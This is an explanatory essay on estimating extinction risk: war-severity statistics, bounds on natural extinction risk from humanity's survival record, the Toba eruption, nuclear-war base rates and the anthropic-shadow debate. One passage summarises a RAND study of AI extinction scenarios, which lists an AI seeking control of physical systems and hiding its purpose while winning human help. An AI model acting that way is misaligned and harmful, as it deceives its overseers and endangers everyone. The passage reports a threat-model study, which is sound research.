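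Large wars between states have been relatively rare since 1945, and many people hope that the underlying risk has fallen, but it is too early to tell from the record of wars alone. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) examines the largest quarter of the 95 wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Five of these began between 1940 and 2003, compared with ten between 1914 and 1939. When Clauset simulated histories in which the risk of war never changes, about 62 per cent of them contained a stretch at least as long and peaceful as the recent one. He calculates that the present peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it could be distinguished from luck on this evidence alone. He doesn't deny that alliances, trade and democracy make war less likely, but any improvement has been too small or too recent to detect in this way. If the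 risk hasn't changed, the chance of another war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War is about 43 per cent per century.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, examined a longer and rougher record of 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years that each killed more than 3,000 people. They counted civilians as well as soldiers and included some mass killings by dictatorships. Their tail is slightly thinner than Clauset's, with each tenfold increase in size making a conflict about 4.6 times as rare, but it too would give an infinite average if it had no upper limit. They also found no trend towards peace.

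Clauset's curve has no upper limit. Cirillo and Taleb adjust their curve to stop at the world's population, which was 7.2 billion when they wrote, because no war can kill more people than there are. This limit makes the average finite. For conflicts equivalent to at least 145,000 deaths in today's population, the historical average is about 18 million deaths, and their corrected estimate is about 37 million. The historical average is lower because the enormous wars that would raise it are so rare that most historical records contain none of them.

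### A cap nobody could see

Cirillo and Taleb's limit does not rule out extinction, because a war that reached it would kill everyone. To guarantee survival, a natural limit would have to be lower, such as a billion deaths in any one conflict. The historical record appears to support such a limit. In their data, the Second World War killed the most people, about 73 million, and the wars of China's Three Kingdoms in the second and third centuries killed the largest share of humanity, about 19 per cent. Even the 19 per cent figure is doubtful. Cirillo and Taleb warn that historians have often combined decades of separate fighting into one named conflict, and that an apparent fall in population in an old Chinese census may partly mean that fewer tax collectors were left to count people.

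But the record would probably look much the same without such a cap. On the curve Cirillo and Taleb fitted to their raw figures, about one in 650 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths would kill more than a billion people. Their data contain 331 such conflicts, so the expected number above a billion is only about one half, and the chance of seeing none is about 60 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if a cap existed. Someone who began with even odds on the cap should therefore favour it by only about 5 to 3 after learning that no war in 2,000 years has killed a billion people. Even those odds are too high, because the world's population did not reach a billion until around 1800, so no earlier war could have killed that many, with or without a cap.

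Clauset calculated that if the pattern of the past two centuries continued, the median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths would be 1,339 years, with a 5 per cent chance of a wait under 400 years. Nautilus reported the figures alongside an interview with him. Such a war would kill about 60 times as many soldiers as any in his data, and he uses the calculation to test whether the pattern could always have held, not to predict when the war would come. He concludes that it could not have, because human history is long enough that a war of this size should have happened already. But small past populations would explain its absence equally well, so the argument doesn't show that people used to be less inclined to fight.

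A better reason to believe in a bound would be a mechanism that stops wars from growing. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) looked for one by comparing battle deaths in each year of a war with those in the next, using data from 1946 to 2008. In civil wars overall, a tenfold or even hundredfold rise from one year to the next was about as common as an equally large fall. But the very largest civil wars tended to become less deadly, which limited their total size. Clauset and colleagues found no such tendency in wars between states, where the risk of further escalation persisted. The evidence on wars between states is thin, with 97 year-to-year changes from 18 wars, compared with 1,415 changes from 188 civil wars. Still, these wars are the most likely to involve large nuclear arsenals, and nobody has found a mechanism that limits their growth.

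### What it would take to kill everyone

The most convincing limit on catastrophes is that people are so numerous and so widely spread. In 2025, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which artificial intelligence was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate.

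In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who led the project, writes that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. He thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. On that estimate, a catastrophe would have to kill all but about one person in two million to cause extinction. The survivors would need to find one another, though. If 99.99 per cent of people died everywhere, a city of a million would have 100 people left and a town of 10,000 would have one. In practice the deaths would be uneven, and remote islands and other isolated communities might lose hardly anyone.

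The researchers concluded that nuclear war would probably not cause human extinction, even if all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads exploded. There are too few warheads to hit everyone or contaminate all farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. But Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill over 5 billion people, mostly through hunger as smoke blocked sunlight and harvests failed. Billions would survive even under that estimate, and other modellers expect less smoke and milder effects.

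RAND's researchers could not rule out extinction from the other two dangers, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate. They thought such heating could in principle make the whole planet uninhabitable, although ordinary climate change would not. But they saw immense practical obstacles to both. An AI system would have to aim at extinction, gain control of the necessary physical systems, win people's help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after the people who maintained it had died. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's conclusion that extinction by any of the three routes is implausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome".

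Intention matters so much because it weakens the protection people get from being spread out. People who live far away from a famine or an ordinary epidemic, or who isolate themselves in time, have a good chance of escaping it. An enemy that wants everyone dead can search for survivors and combine methods so that each reaches people the others would spare. Human resilience is therefore strong evidence against accidental extinction, but much weaker evidence against deliberate extinction.

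The RAND study may still overstate the difficulty of causing human extinction. It examined only three methods, and a capable enemy might find others. It also focused on whether an attack could kill everyone, but an enemy that already controlled the world could kill everyone slowly, by any means it chose. AI systems have become much more capable since the report came out in May 2025, so its findings about the physical difficulty of killing everyone will probably stay accurate longer than any judgement about what such systems can do.

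According to the report, a small population living among the ruins of one disaster would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could be high even if the first disaster left enough people to recover. Survivors might also never rebuild, which would be an existential catastrophe, though not extinction. If vacuum decay is possible, humanity's numbers and adaptability would not protect it.

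### How much a missing bound matters

Nobody has found a natural limit that would stop every catastrophe short of extinction, but little follows from this about how likely extinction is. Cirillo and Taleb's war data can be used for an extreme extrapolation, in which their raw curve is extended upward without any limit. At the rate at which conflicts appear in their data, a conflict large enough to kill 8 billion people would then occur about once in 16,000 years, which is a chance of roughly 0.6 per cent per century. So even without a limit, the risk of extinction from war in any given century would be small, though well worth reducing.

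That number could well be too high or too low. The last few million people would be much harder to kill than the first few billion, which a curve fitted to wars that killed at most a fifth of humanity doesn't reflect. The curve also barely reflects new weapons. Cirillo and Taleb note that a war in ancient Italy could not have harmed anyone in Australia, whereas people now have the connections and technology to wipe out the whole population.

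Experts who agree that no bound is known can therefore still disagree about the odds. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie wrote in 2017 that the chance of an engineered disease causing human extinction was extremely low but not zero. In 2020 Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over the next century. Neither estimate relies on a natural limit. They differ because of different assumptions about how many people will be able to make such a disease, whether any would want to, and how well everyone else would defend themselves.

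## What humanity's long survival shows

No known limit would stop every catastrophe, but humanity has still survived for a long time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the length of that survival to work out how large the natural risk of extinction could be. Adding up the risks from known hazards, such as asteroids and volcanoes, would leave out any that nobody has discovered. The survival record reflects both kinds, because undiscovered hazards could also have killed our ancestors.

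The argument works only if people today face natural risks no greater than their ancestors did. The risks may well have fallen, because there are now more people, living in more places, with better technology. The argument would still hold in that case, since it only sets an upper limit on the risk.

### From fossils to a limit

The oldest fossils of anatomically modern humans from Ethiopia date from about 195,000 years ago, so take the record to be 200,000 years long. If the extinction rate μ is constant, the chance of lasting that long is e^(−200,000μ), and this is the likelihood of μ. For a rate of one in 100 million per year, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use as their baseline, the likelihood is almost exactly 1. It falls as the rate rises. To find the rate at which it has fallen to one in a million, set

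e^(−200,000μ) = 10⁻⁶, which gives μ = 13.8 / 200,000 ≈ 6.9 × 10⁻⁵

where 13.8 is the natural logarithm of a million. This is a chance of about 1 in 14,000 per year. For a likelihood of one in ten the logarithm is 2.3, and the rate comes out at about 1 in 87,000 per year.

A longer record of survival gives a tighter limit on the risk of extinction. The count can start with a fossil from Morocco, about 315,000 years old, that is modern in most respects but has a more primitive braincase. It can also start earlier, when the ancestors of modern humans split from the Neanderthals or when the genus *Homo* appeared.

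| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly limit at a likelihood of one in ten (per century) | Yearly limit at one in a million (per century) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 (0.1%) | 1 in 14,000 (0.7%) |
| Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 (0.07%) | 1 in 23,000 (0.4%) |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 (0.04%) | 1 in 43,000 (0.2%) |
| Genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 (0.01%) | 1 in 140,000 (0.07%) |

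If the natural risk of extinction were 0.7 per cent per century, humanity would have had only about a one in a million chance of surviving its first 200,000 years. Hardly any starting opinion could outweigh a likelihood that low, so the natural risk is almost certainly below 0.7 per cent per century. This is the surest limit the survival record gives, but it is weaker than it looks, because a risk that high would leave humanity only an even chance of lasting another 10,000 years.

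The limit of 0.1 per cent is more reassuring but less well supported. A species with an extinction rate of 1 in 87,000 per year has a 10 per cent chance of lasting 200,000 years, so humanity's survival for that long does not rule out such a rate. Someone who thought that rate 10 times as likely as a negligible one before considering this evidence should now think the two equally likely.

The record of the whole genus gives much lower limits, but it is less direct evidence about our species. Several human species were alive at once for much of the past two million years, so the genus could survive a disaster that ended one of them, but only our species is left now. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also consider the objection that only a surviving species can do this calculation, and conclude that this probably hasn't distorted the limits much.

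### Other species and known hazards

Extinction rates in other species might show whether the limits are badly wrong. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a background rate of two extinctions per century for every 10,000 species. At that rate, a natural risk of 0.7 per cent per century would make humans about 35 times as likely to die out as a typical species. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite several fossil estimates for mammals. The highest is slightly below this background rate, and others are several times lower. Humans should be safer than most mammals because they live almost everywhere and eat almost anything, although large bodies and long generations are sometimes associated with higher risk.

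Extinct relatives of modern humans tended to die out somewhat sooner than the average mammal species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median for hominins, the group that includes humans and their closest extinct relatives, is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Either figure implies an extinction rate of around one in a million per year. Some of that risk may not be natural, since our ancestors probably helped drive some of these species to extinction.

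A natural disaster that was sure to kill everyone and struck more often than once every 14,000 years would refute even the most cautious limit on the rate of natural extinction. Astronomers and geologists know of no such disaster. Asteroids at least a kilometre across hit the Earth about once every 500,000 years, and those at least five kilometres across about once every 6 million. Flood basalts, enormous outpourings of lava that geologists link to mass extinctions, occur about once every 32 million years. Mass extinctions occur about once every 30 million years, even if one counts 18 in the past 541 million years instead of only the five largest.

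Volcanic eruptions that throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material come closest. An older estimate put them more than a million years apart, but a 2018 estimate reduced that to 17,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that this rate exceeds their surest limit of one in 14,000 per year, though one in 17,000 is slightly below it. The rate is still far above their tighter limit of one in 87,000, which can hold only if most such eruptions leave survivors. Evidently most do, since at that rate people would have lived through about a dozen in 200,000 years. If each had had an even chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving them all would have been about one in 4,000.

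None of this evidence could prove the limits correct, but the fossil rates suggest that the natural risk is only about 0.01 or 0.02 per cent per century, much less than the 0.7 per cent that the human record almost rules out.

### The Toba eruption

Toba, a volcano on the Indonesian island of Sumatra, erupted about 74,000 years ago and produced thousands of cubic kilometres of ash. It was probably the largest eruption humans have lived through. In the 1990s some researchers argued that it had caused a volcanic winter that left only a small number of people alive. If they were right, humanity may have survived this long partly by luck, and natural disasters may be more dangerous than its long survival suggests.

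The newest evidence against this comes from the bottom of Lake Chala, on the border between Kenya and Tanzania. In *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, Park, Lane and colleagues (2026) studied layers of the lake's mud that each formed in less than a year. Diatoms, algae with glassy shells, bloom there in the cool dry season and leave a light layer in the mud, while a dark layer forms during the rest of the year. Cooler weather stirs the lake more deeply and brings up nutrients, so the light layer is thicker.

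In the lake's sediment, a light layer about 1.2 millimetres thick lies just above a thin band of Toba's ash. Such layers had been faint or missing for some 260 years before it. The next dark layer is unusually thin, which suggests poor rains. By the third year the lake was mixing less deeply again. Light layers about as thick also formed in later decades, with no eruption to explain them. Park and colleagues conclude that the drought lasted less than two years. They calculate that the eruption cannot have cooled the region by more than 1 °C, and their best estimate of the maximum cooling is about 0.5 °C. They think people in Africa probably did not suffer much.

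Evidence from one lake can't show what happened elsewhere, but other evidence also counts against a near-extinction. Archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. Most great apes show no sign of a population crash at that time, with the possible exceptions of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans. Clarkson, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago*, found evidence of people living much closer to the volcano before and after it erupted.

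*Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* describes a gap in the archaeological record of south-east Arabia between 80,000 and 60,000 years ago, with different stone tools before and after it, and suggests that the Toba eruption could have wiped out the local population. But a 20,000-year gap is much too long to attribute to one eruption, and people elsewhere survived whatever caused it.

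Humanity therefore seems more likely to have withstood Toba comfortably than to have barely survived it. Another eruption of the same size could still be worse, because the cooling depends mainly on how much sulphur reaches the upper atmosphere. Estimates for Toba run from 100 million to 9 billion tonnes of sulphur, but evidence from ice cores suggests only about 200 million.

### Dangers our ancestors did not face

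The limits apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over the past few hundred thousand years. If the risk of extinction has varied, the same calculation limits only its average over the whole period, which a recent rise would hardly change. Suppose the risk had jumped in 1945 from almost nothing to 1 per cent per year. Humanity would still have had about a 44 per cent chance of lasting until 2026. The entire 200,000-year record of survival is therefore only a little more than twice as likely without such a jump as with it.

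Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to show how easily a new danger could exceed the natural limits. Take the lower end of Kennedy's estimate, a one in three chance of nuclear war, and suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction. The chance of extinction that year was then

1/3 × 1/1,000 = 1/3,000

which is nearly five times the surest natural limit of 1 in 14,000 and 290 times the tightest limit of 1 in 870,000.

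Kennedy's figure was an impression, and the one in a thousand is a supposition. The comparison also sets one of the most dangerous years of the nuclear age against averages over hundreds of thousands of years. Averaged over the 81 years since 1945, the crisis adds a risk of about 1 in 243,000 per year. That is below both limits from the 200,000-year record but more than three times the tightest limit of all, even without counting other crises or other weapons. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that anthropogenic risk is probably greater than natural risk, but admit that judging it "relies far more on speculation". Their conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on the new dangers being large, which the record of survival can't show.

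### Natural diseases in modern conditions

Human activity can also make natural dangers worse. A government might mistake the explosion of a small asteroid for a nuclear attack and retaliate. Air travel can now spread a disease that would once have died out in one valley.

In *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk*, Manheim (2018) objects to analysts who infer that enormous pandemics must be rare because history contains almost none. He argues that the historical data suffer from selection bias and that the causes of pandemics change over time. He concludes that the risk is more uncertain than these analysts suggest, though not necessarily high.

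The changes have been large. About 1 billion people lived in towns and cities in 1960, and nearly 4 billion do now, according to the Center for Global Development. The number of chickens in the world has grown from 3.9 billion in 1961 to 21.7 billion, most of them on factory farms. Tourists make 1.2 billion international trips in a normal year, whereas for much of history most people rarely left communities of 250 or fewer.

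Much of the 200,000-year record may provide little evidence about the danger of epidemics. Houldcroft and Underdown (2023) note in *Infectious disease in the Pleistocene* that researchers have traditionally associated epidemic disease with the rise of farming, which brought larger settled populations and closer contact with animals. If that view is right, the relevant record is only about 12,000 years long. The same method then gives an upper limit on the risk of about 1 in 5,200 per year, or nearly 2 per cent per century, at a likelihood of one in ten, and about 11 per cent per century at a likelihood of one in a million.

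Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that modern conditions might raise the risk. But they point out that a chance of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 per year would mean that human activity has multiplied the ancient risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 on the tightest limit. Human activity would then account for most of the danger, even if the germ itself was natural.

Modern conditions might also make people safer. Freethink's *Air travel could be stopping the next plague* describes a University of Oxford model in which frequent travel keeps exposing people to mild strains of a disease, which protects them better when a deadlier strain appears. This works only if a milder relative of the deadly strain is already circulating, so it would not help against an entirely unfamiliar germ.

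Published estimates of the risk from natural pandemics are low. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* reports that participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 0.05 per cent for human extinction by 2100, and that Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.01 per cent over the next century. Manheim's objection means that nobody can confirm these estimates by pointing to 200,000 years of survival, though it doesn't show that they are too low.

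### Eighty years without nuclear war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. On the 81st anniversary, the city's mayor, Shiro Suzuki, called the theory of nuclear deterrence "extremely dangerous and fragile", as Yamaguchi (2026) reports in *Nagasaki marks 81st atomic bomb anniversary*. Supporters of deterrence can point to the absence of nuclear attacks over those 81 years as a sign that it works.

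People often use Laplace's rule of succession to turn a record like this into a probability. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) recounts how Laplace applied the rule to whether the Sun will rise tomorrow. He counted 1,826,213 sunrises in 5,000 years of history, which gives a chance of about one in 1.8 million that the Sun won't rise tomorrow. He added that anyone who understood what regulates the days should be incomparably more confident that it will rise.

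Applied to nuclear war, the rule assumes that every year has the same unknown probability p of war, and that what happens in one year doesn't affect the next. It also assumes that, before any evidence comes in, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After n years without war, the likelihood of p is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of war next year is the average of p, weighted by that likelihood:

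∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. With n = 81, the chance is 1 in 83, or about 1.2 per cent.

The weakest of these assumptions is that all values of p start out equally plausible. With n = 0, the rule gives a 50 per cent chance of war in the first year, which nobody would have believed. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the rule therefore usually exaggerates the chance of events that have never happened, and proposes starting from a more sensible figure. Starting from 2 per cent, the corrected rule would now give 1 in 131, or about 0.8 per cent.

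The answer also depends on whether one counts in years, months or decades. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, remove this problem by treating time as continuous. If an event has not happened during a period T, they put the chance that it stays away for a further period t at

1 / (1 + t/T)

For nuclear war, this formula gives about an 11 per cent chance in the next ten years and 55 per cent in the next hundred. It closely resembles a rule the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived from our place in time. The formula still starts from the assumption that war was fairly likely to come early, so Sevilla and Erdil warn against relying on it when there was good reason to expect a long wait.

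Laplace's rule can't help anyone decide whether some law prevents nuclear war. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) explains that the rule gives zero probability to a pattern holding forever, however long it has held so far. One could change the starting assumptions and give such a law an even chance of being true. After 81 years without nuclear war, the odds in its favour would then be 82 to 1. But nearly all of that advantage would come from comparing the law with a range of yearly risks that includes absurdly high ones. If the alternative were instead a steady risk of 0.1 per cent per year, which had a 92 per cent chance of producing the same record, the odds would hardly move from even.

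Eighty-one years without nuclear war make a high annual risk implausible. If the risk had been 5 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding war for that long would have been less than 2 per cent. At 3 per cent per year the chance would have been about 8 per cent, and at 1 per cent about 44 per cent. The record is therefore good evidence against an annual risk of 5 per cent, but only weak evidence for 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent.

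Other methods give figures in the same range. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, combined several kinds of evidence to estimate an annual risk of about 1.1 per cent for any nuclear war and 0.38 per cent for one between the United States and Russia. Graves, in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, counts only two major crises, in Cuba in 1962 and over a Soviet false alarm in 1983, and estimates an 11 per cent chance of nuclear war in 40 years, or about 0.3 per cent per year. That estimate depends on an assumption about how often such a crisis would lead to war, and two crises that ended without war provide little evidence to test it.

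The danger changes over time, but all of these yearly figures treat it as constant. One country had nuclear weapons in 1945. At the start of 2026, nine countries together had about 12,187, with more than 2,000 on high alert, according to *World nuclear forces*, a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The total is still falling, but SIPRI warns in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that governments are relying more on these weapons and that the risk of miscalculation is rising. If that is right, an average over the past 81 years will understate the danger in the next few years.

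## Whether survivors underestimate past danger

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues based their limits on natural risk on a record that could never have shown human extinction. If a disaster had killed everyone 100,000 years ago, no one would be here to date the fossils. This is an observation selection effect, a distortion that arises because people can gather evidence only where there are people. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) gave that name to the past catastrophes that no one could discover because they would have left no observers. They argued that estimating the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars by counting past events systematically underestimates the risk of the most destructive ones.

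The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees, arguing in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks and that people can read the historical record in the ordinary way.

### Disasters missing from the record

The model behind the shadow is simple, and one of its inventors had published it three years earlier. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, supposes that a disaster strikes in a given period with probability P and that, if it strikes, humanity survives with probability Q. The period can then go three ways:

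- no disaster, with probability 1 − P;
- a disaster with survivors, with probability PQ;
- a disaster without survivors, with probability P(1 − Q).

Only the first two leave anybody to look back. Their probabilities add up to 1 − P + PQ, so the chance that survivors find a disaster in the period is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković's example is an eruption like Toba's, or slightly larger, with an even chance of happening in any million years and a 10 per cent chance of leaving survivors. Of 1,000 copies of the Earth, 500 would have no eruption in that time, and 500 would have one that people survive in only 50 cases. That leaves 550 inhabited Earths, of which 50, or one in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance is one in two, so the frequency that survivors find is 5.5 times too low. Over a longer history, survivors should expect to find eruptions in about one in 11 of the million-year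 periods.

The error is P divided by the expected frequency, or (1 − P + PQ)/Q, and it grows as disasters become deadlier. If only one eruption in 100 left survivors, the error would be a factor of about 50. If none did, survivors would find no eruptions in their past, whatever P was. For events certain to end humanity, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

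### Survival as evidence

Thomas accepts the formula. Someone who already knew that P was one half should expect to find eruptions in only one period in 11. But nobody knows P, so people have to infer it from the frequency they find. They also know that they are alive, which is much more likely if eruptions are rare.

Suppose people know that Q is 0.1, look back over 11 periods and find one eruption. Compare two hypotheses: that P is 1/2, as the shadow argument would suggest, and that P is 1/11, which matches the record. The chance of surviving all 11 periods is

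(1 − P + PQ)¹¹

which is about 0.14 per cent if P is 1/2 and 39 per cent if P is 1/11. Survival therefore favours the lower rate by about 281 to 1. Among survivors, however, finding exactly one eruption is more likely at the higher rate. The probability is about 39 per cent if P is 1/2 and 10 per cent if P is 1/11, which favours the higher rate by about 3.9 to 1. This second comparison is the anthropic shadow, and it is real. But putting the two together still favours the lower rate, by about 72 to 1.

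A gambler who knew that a coin was either fair or biased to land heads one time in 11 would reach the same odds, 72 to 1, after seeing one head in 11 flips. The deadliness of the eruptions therefore makes no difference to the odds. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel exactly whatever the numbers, and he attributes the shadow argument to base-rate neglect. It is the same error to take a negative result from a good medical test as proof of health when the patient was almost certain to be ill beforehand. The frequency of past eruptions is evidence for a higher rate, but survival has already made high rates very improbable.

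Thomas applies the same reasoning to eruptions that nobody could survive. Survivors always find a record with no such eruptions, but a record that stays clear over many periods is still improbable unless eruptions are rare. He compares it to a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times in a row. Estimating the chance of heads at exactly zero would probably be an underestimate, since the true chance can't be lower and might be higher, but that error has nothing to do with observers.

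The cancellation concerns how often disasters happen, but the chance of extinction also depends on how deadly they are. If P is known but Q is not, a record with few disasters gives people little evidence about Q, because they learn about Q only from the disasters they have lived through. A species that has survived one enormous eruption has good evidence that such eruptions are rare, but much weaker evidence that it would survive the next one.

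### A dog that never barks

To find out where a selection effect could enter, Thomas starts with an ordinary coin and changes one thing at a time. Jacob flips a coin n times to estimate p, its chance of landing heads, and it lands heads on a share f of the flips. Any particular sequence with that many heads has probability

p^(fn) × (1 − p)^(n − fn)

This is highest when p equals f, and the peak narrows as n grows, so after enough flips Jacob should be confident that p is close to f.

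Suppose Jacob also has a dog, Gemma, who barks with probability 1 − q each time she sees heads, and she never barks. Given fn heads, the probability of her silence is q^(fn), which does not depend on p. Once Jacob has counted the heads, he therefore learns nothing more about the coin from her silence.

In the next case, each flip is a generation on Earth, heads is an eruption, and a bark is an eruption that ends life there. Jill, a Martian, studies the Earth from a safe distance. She learns that eruptions came before a share f of the generations so far, and that none ended life there. Her position is like Jacob's, so she too should conclude that the chance of an eruption is close to f. No shadow hides any of the Earth's past from her, because she would have existed even if everyone on Earth had died.

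Jack lives on Earth in the same generation as Jill, and they can know all the same facts about the planet's history. Jill could have discovered a dead Earth and Jack could not. Thomas argues that this makes no difference, because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could easily have had different evidence.

One might object that Jack can work out that no eruption was fatal without investigating, whereas Jill has to check. Thomas answers that Jack also had to find out that he lives on Earth, and in which generation. Before he knew that, he couldn't rule out being Jill.

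### Nets and centenarians

The shadow argument is appealing partly because it resembles real mistakes. Suppose Sarah fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes, and catches only fish longer than six inches. She'd be foolish to infer that the pond has no small fish. Thomas points out that whether this inference is foolish depends on how she got the net. If someone had carefully designed it to catch every fish in that pond, the size of the holes would be good evidence that the pond had no small fish, even though Sarah still couldn't have caught one.

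Similarly, David looks for ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. He has learned almost nothing about the diet, because he would have found ten such people even if it were quite unhealthy. But if he had picked ten young people on the diet at random, and all of them had reached 100, he would have excellent evidence that the diet is healthy.

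Jill is like the second David, because she would have been watching the Earth whatever happened to it. It is harder to settle whether Jack is like her. His case resembles the first David's if we imagine that something first looked for a planet with survivors and then placed him on it, but the second David's if he simply belongs to one planet, which might have died and didn't.

### Being one observer and not another

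Thomas expects controversy over one step, which concerns what a person can infer from learning who he is. A fatal eruption changes how many people ever live. Suppose someone knows that the world contains either 10 people or 100, thinks both equally likely, and doesn't know which person he is. He then learns that he is Jacob. His chance of being Jacob was 1 in 10 in the smaller world and 1 in 100 in the larger one, so learning this favours the smaller world by 10 to 1.

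The same shift can conflict with ordinary reasoning about chance. If a coin is fair and heads would lead to fewer people, someone who gives heads a probability of one half before learning who he is must give it more than one half afterwards. His belief can match the coin's known chance before he learns who he is or after, but generally not both.

Thomas thinks people should match their beliefs to known chances after they learn who, where and when they are. He says the matching rule applies in normal circumstances, and having no idea of any of these things is hardly normal. It would also be unfortunate if nobody could reason about a coin toss without first working out how many people it might bring into existence. His approach is sensible but not the only option. People who match their beliefs to the chances before learning these things face the puzzles that produce the doomsday argument that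 humanity will probably end soon.

Even they need not accept the shadow, because the choice affects Jack and Jill alike. Once each knows everything about the two planets except whether they are Jack or Jill, only those two possibilities remain, whatever the rate of eruptions. Thomas counts the two as equally likely, so learning that he is Jack gives Jack no evidence about the rate. Some philosophers allow any consistent set of starting beliefs, so on their view Jack could weight the two unequally, but nothing in the story gives him a reason to.

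### How long observers take to arise

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took the shadow seriously and tested how far it could distort their limits. Perhaps a species needs a long time before it can date its own fossils and analyse the results. If so, no short history could ever have a historian. They assume that humans became capable of this at some point before dying out, and work out how improbable a 200,000-year record would then be at each extinction rate. They do this for four accounts of how observers arise:

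- by a single lucky step that is equally likely in every year, such as a mutation that made complex language possible;
- by a single step that becomes more likely over time, perhaps as populations grow;
- by several steps in sequence, such as improvements in tools and culture;
- after a fixed wait, with no element of chance.

Under the first account the correction is small. If the step takes 200,000 years on average, the limit of 1 in 87,000 per year loosens to about 1 in 58,000. If it takes so long that observers hardly ever arise, the likelihood of an extinction rate μ after t years approaches

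(1 + μt) e^(−μt)

instead of e^(−μt). The limit is then about 1 in 51,000, and the surest limit moves only from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000.

The correction stays small because species that produce observers despite a high risk of extinction usually do so early. Suppose a species faces a one in 1,000 chance of extinction per year and would need a million years, on average, to produce observers. Nearly every such species dies out first. The few that succeed do so after about 1,000 years on average, since hardly any last much longer. Humans have found a longer record of survival than the observers in those species would.

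The second and third accounts give much the same result unless they make early observers almost impossible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues needed a sequence of 16 steps, or a single step whose probability rose very steeply, to make a 200,000-year record typical at an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 per year. Either assumption puts the chance of observers appearing within the first 10,000 years below one in a trillion.

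A fixed wait does cause serious bias. If every species needs exactly τ years, the likelihood becomes

e^(−μ(t − τ))

and only the years after τ count as evidence. With a wait of 190,000 years, the useful part of humanity's record would shrink to 10,000 years and every limit would be 20 times weaker. The surest limit would then be about 1 in 720 per year. With a wait of 200,000 years the record would exclude nothing.

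Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a rigid timetable implausible. Suppose the wait is 200,000 years and the extinction rate is one in 10,000 per year. The chance of surviving the wait is then e^(−20), which they give as 1 in 200 million but is about 1 in 485 million. Anyone who believes humanity was that lucky should also consider the chance that science could have appeared within 10,000 years of the first modern humans. That was surely unlikely, but it is hard to defend putting the chance below 1 in 485 million. The corrected figure therefore makes their argument slightly stronger.

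Archaeological evidence also suggests that there was no fixed timetable. Symbolic art and finely made blades became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, yet some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago. If groups of the same species could reach that stage more than 100,000 years apart, the time it took to develop science could probably have varied too. The fossil extinction rates of other mammals, which fit the limits, hardly depend on whether humans were lucky.

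### Whether the limits need correcting

According to Thomas, even the small corrections are a mistake. The four models take it as given that humans became observers, and then ask what more people can learn from the length of the record. But becoming observers required survival, so it was evidence about the extinction rate already. People also know that observers have arisen by now, and not merely that they arise at some time. The likelihood of everything known is

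e^(−200,000μ) × F

where F is the chance that observers have arisen within 200,000 years, given that the species is still alive. F depends on how fast humans develop and not on μ, so it cancels whenever one compares two extinction rates, and the original limits return unchanged.

This holds even with a fixed wait of 200,000 years. The chance that humans survive that long is about 1 in 485 million at an extinction rate of one in 10,000 per year, and almost 100 per cent at one in 100 million per year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues disregard that difference because no one could have observed the outcome in which humans died out. Thomas counts it as evidence. He seems right to, since people could discover why humans needed 200,000 years only by studying biology and history, and anyone who discovers that humans needed a long quiet period also learns that they had one.

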